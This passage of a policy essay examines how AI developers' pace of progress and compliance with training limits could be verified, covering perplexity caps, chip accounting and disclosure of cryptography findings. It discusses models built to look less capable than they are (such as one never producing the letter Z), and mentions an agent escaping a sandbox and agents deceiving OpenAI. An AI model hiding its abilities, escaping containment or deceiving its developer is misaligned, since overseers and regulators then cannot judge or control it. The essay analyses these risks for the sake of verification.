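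Comparing companies is harder still, because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. An inspector could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

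Deliberate manipulation would be harder to rule out. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but under a perplexity limit they would want their models to look worse than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. Its perplexity on normal text is therefore infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. An attested score would not reveal the trick, because the score would be accurate.

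Anyone would notice a missing letter, but subtler manipulations may exist. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model slightly further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They admit that legitimate changes could look like manipulation. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to change how it splits up text.

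In the game, unclear rules raise the false accusation rate, f. Suppose auditors catch 50% of evasions but also accuse honest developers 30% of the time. The agreement fails because it needs a detection rate of 53%. If clearer definitions cut false accusations to 10%, the agreement needs a detection rate of only 40%, so it survives even though auditors still catch 50% of evasions. Companies could agree on many of these definitions now, before they agree on a limit.

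Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably as part of a wider set of limits. Their other main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that broke the agreement could then get ahead very quickly. This would increase the reward for cheating, so Larsen and colleagues also want to limit the search for new pretraining methods.

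According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures can work better than one if a cheat has to evade all of them. If each independently caught 40% of cheats and wrongly accused 10% of honest developers, together they would catch 78% of cheats (d = 0.78) and wrongly accuse 27% of honest developers (f = 0.27). Their d would be comfortably above the 0.51 they would need, whereas one such measure alone would only just be good enough.

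Both companies have reported slowing down unilaterally. Constantin writes that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, and Faisal writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. Neither pause can have reassured rivals as much as it should have, because rivals had no obvious way to confirm it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors. If every major developer did this, evaluators could confirm such a pause within days.

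### Three companies with three yardsticks

Developers also have to agree on what is happening in AI development before they can agree on how to slow it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) covered a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

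On 29 November, The News International covered an interview in which Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

| Company | Measure | Reported change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its version of Epoch AI's capability index, as assessed by METR | About 2 times as fast since October 2025 |
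| OpenAI | Log-perplexity on its own code | About 7 times as fast since early 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Its own capability index | No significant change by October 2026 |

OpenAI's figure covers only pretraining, and nobody knows how much capability a given fall in perplexity brings, so the two companies' figures don't show that OpenAI has sped up more than three times as much as Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress between them must have come from something other than lower perplexity.

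Google's two statements are also compatible. AI may have started contributing much more between October and late November, or it may have been contributing all along while the remaining problems got harder, so that the company needed its help just to keep progress steady. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have only a summary of the index and a remark in an interview.

This confusion can make any agreement harder to reach, because a company that reports no speed-up has little reason to accept limits meant for one that does, and a rival may suspect it of choosing a flattering index. Applying the same index to all three companies' internal models, dated by when staff first used them, would resolve much of the confusion. METR dated models this way at Anthropic, so an assessor with enough access can do it.

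Secrecy about basic facts can also mislead lawmakers. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold. A single larger model may still bring a developer under them, but legislators chose the number without knowing how much computing power frontier models would need. This case supports the 2025 recommendation by Bommasani and colleagues that policymakers be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value.

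### Verification between states

An agreement among American companies would not bind a Chinese laboratory. Constantin recalls that Altman urged the UN Security Council in September to have countries adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Governments would need stronger evidence than companies do, because a state can order its developers to lie, guard a hidden data centre with soldiers and spend billions to evade inspection.

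*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the US and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. It starts with chips, because frontier training needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

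Chips could instead prove their location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and uses it elsewhere, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

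Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and proves that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for example, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours.

| Chips in the data centre | Chip-hours a year | Share to account for under a limit of 10^26 | Under a limit of 10^25 |
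|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 million | 21% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 92% | 99.2% |

As training methods improve, a dangerous model takes less computing power to train, so the limit has to fall and inspectors can tolerate fewer unexplained hours. Several small data centres might also share one training run over a network. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could all pass the 21% test and still have enough unexplained hours in total for several forbidden runs, so inspectors would have to add up the hours for the whole country.

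To check the register, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A promising alternative is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but could not efficiently exchange the huge volume of numbers needed for a large training run. Inspectors could verify this without seeing any code.

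Governments may also want to test each other's models. They could use enclaves, as in the audits described earlier, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The two also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can cover almost any kind of violation. But a whistleblower in an authoritarian country would take an enormous risk, so these methods might reveal less about authoritarian countries than about others.

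*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in November 2024 that governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Most of the technical methods still needed years of development. A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be especially hard to verify because inspectors would need access to the model and possibly its training data. Limits on chips and their connections are cruder but easier to check, so they may be a better starting point for rivals that expect each other to cheat.

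### Who has to prove what

A government can require evidence within its own country, but it must still decide what happens when that evidence is missing, which is a sharper form of the evidence dilemma. Without the evidence, a developer may release a model if regulators have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours whoever holds the data. A developer that benefits from the current rules can protect them by not running a test or not publishing the results. In California's handling of the Hugging Face breach, for example, the duty to report depended partly on whether agents had deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI held most of the evidence on that point.

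Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy but define evidence broadly. Medicine often prioritises randomised trials, but they consider the science of testing AI too immature for a comparable standard. They would therefore also count simulations, adversarial tests, projections and the history of other technologies as evidence. Like Casper and colleagues, they want policy to generate better evidence for later decisions. They don't argue for or against any particular bill.

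The main difference between the two sides is that Casper and colleagues worry about governments waiting too long, while Bommasani and colleagues also want interventions to preserve AI's benefits. Neither position fully resolves who should bear the risk before the evidence is available.

A regulator can prompt developers to disclose evidence by changing what it assumes about those that stay silent. Suppose three developers know that their models have a 2%, 10% and 30% chance of a serious flaw, while the regulator knows only that the average is 14%. If the regulator must prove danger before acting, all three can stay silent. Suppose instead that it assumes each silent developer is as risky as the average silent developer, and adds safeguards accordingly. The safest developer then publishes its evidence to avoid being treated as a 14% risk. This raises the average for the other two to 20%, so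 the second publishes as well, and the regulator can infer that the third developer's risk is 30%.

This works only if others can check the evidence, because otherwise the third developer would also claim 2%. It also fails if silence has an innocent explanation. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report may be sincere, but a developer with something to hide could give the same reason. A confidential route to the regulator removes that excuse, because a company can disclose the evidence without helping its rivals.

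Demanding complete proof of safety would go too far, because no test can show that a model has no dangerous abilities. A fairer division of the burden of proof would make developers responsible for evidence that only they can produce, such as logs, test results and records of their training runs. Regulators would still have to show that a restriction would do more good than harm. If a developer refused to produce its evidence, the regulator could assume the worst that the evidence might plausibly have shown.

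### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Both sides of this debate cite the tobacco companies' campaign to create doubt about the harms of smoking. The comparison is strongest on incentives. A company that profits from delay can always call for more research, and if it owns the relevant data, it can also keep that research from ever being conclusive.

AI's critics have a harder time gathering evidence than tobacco's critics did. Doctors could observe smokers and count cancer cases without the industry's permission, but outsiders can't observe an AI model that a developer uses only internally. Some of the catastrophes that AI's critics worry about have also never happened. Waiting for statistics on actual harm, which made some sense for cigarettes in 1950, makes little sense for an event that society might not recover from.

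The comparison is misleading in other respects. Tobacco companies denied the danger, whereas OpenAI's leaders have publicly asked for limits on their own industry's products, and Pachocki published figures that help competitors. AI companies can also gain by making their models sound powerful, because this raises their share price and may persuade a government to favour them. A sceptical regulator should therefore check alarming claims as well as reassuring ones.

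Smokers would have lost little of value if governments had acted sooner, but unnecessary limits on AI could postpone medical treatments or better defences against hackers. Nobody could have used the tobacco companies' secret research to build a more dangerous cigarette, whereas some evidence about AI is dangerous to publish, so outsiders can't treat all secrecy as a sign of guilt. The tobacco precedent supports compulsory record-keeping and independent access much better than it supports a ban, because those measures work whether the company is lying, mistaken or right.

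### Cryptography and degrees of secrecy

In late 2026 AI companies handled two sets of findings about cryptography very differently. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the others support the security of some lattice systems. The proof-checking software Lean had verified the proofs. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then judged the practical consequences. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) concluded that the attack doesn't break two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to these standards.

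The Lean software could establish that the theorems were true, but the panel had to work out what they meant for the systems that banks and governments are installing. Anyone who disagreed with the panel could read the same papers and explain why.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact discovery dates.

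| | Lattice results | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | New standards meant to resist quantum computers | Some cryptography in use today, with no algorithm named |
| What the public has | Papers and machine-checked proofs | A joint statement and government notices |
| Who can judge them | Any cryptographer | The two companies and the US officials they told |
| Official or expert view | The standards hold, but the attack may improve | No immediate threat, but switch to the new standards sooner |

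The case for restricting publication is strong. If an attack works against systems in use, publishing it would help criminals and spies immediately, while defenders might need years to replace the software. Even naming the algorithm would show rivals where to look. Because publication can't be undone, the companies have reason to wait, and they can still publish later. A delay also gives a government time to protect its most important systems first.

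There are strong arguments for openness too. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so they need to know when somebody succeeds. Organisations with limited staff would like to know which systems to replace first. Outsiders can't assess the claim that there is no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) objects that two companies and a few officials now hold this knowledge privately.

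Partial disclosure also caused problems. The Rupture Brief reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), people who lacked details spread rumours that attackers would soon be able to break into banks and large parts of the internet. The companies' statement came three days later and still didn't reveal whether the flaws only weaken certain systems or break them completely.

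Secrecy also delays others less than it seems to. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could too, including one in another country. The companies make a related argument against restricting research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to continue the research and switch quickly, but not to publish every method.

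Some checks would reveal little to an attacker. The government could show the findings to a small panel of independent cryptographers, who would publish only how urgent the danger is. If the companies claim a practical attack, the panel could create new secret keys and ask the companies to recover them from public information. The companies could also leave a dated hash of the findings with an outside party. Once they publish the findings, anyone could confirm what they knew in December 2026 and judge whether "no immediate threat" was fair.

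Until then, the public evidence is strong enough to justify only some decisions. Organisations already had to move to the new standards eventually, so a credible warning is enough reason to start sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. If the warning turned out to be exaggerated, a ban on AI research into cryptography would do far more harm than an early move, so a government that wanted a ban should first let independent experts examine the findings.
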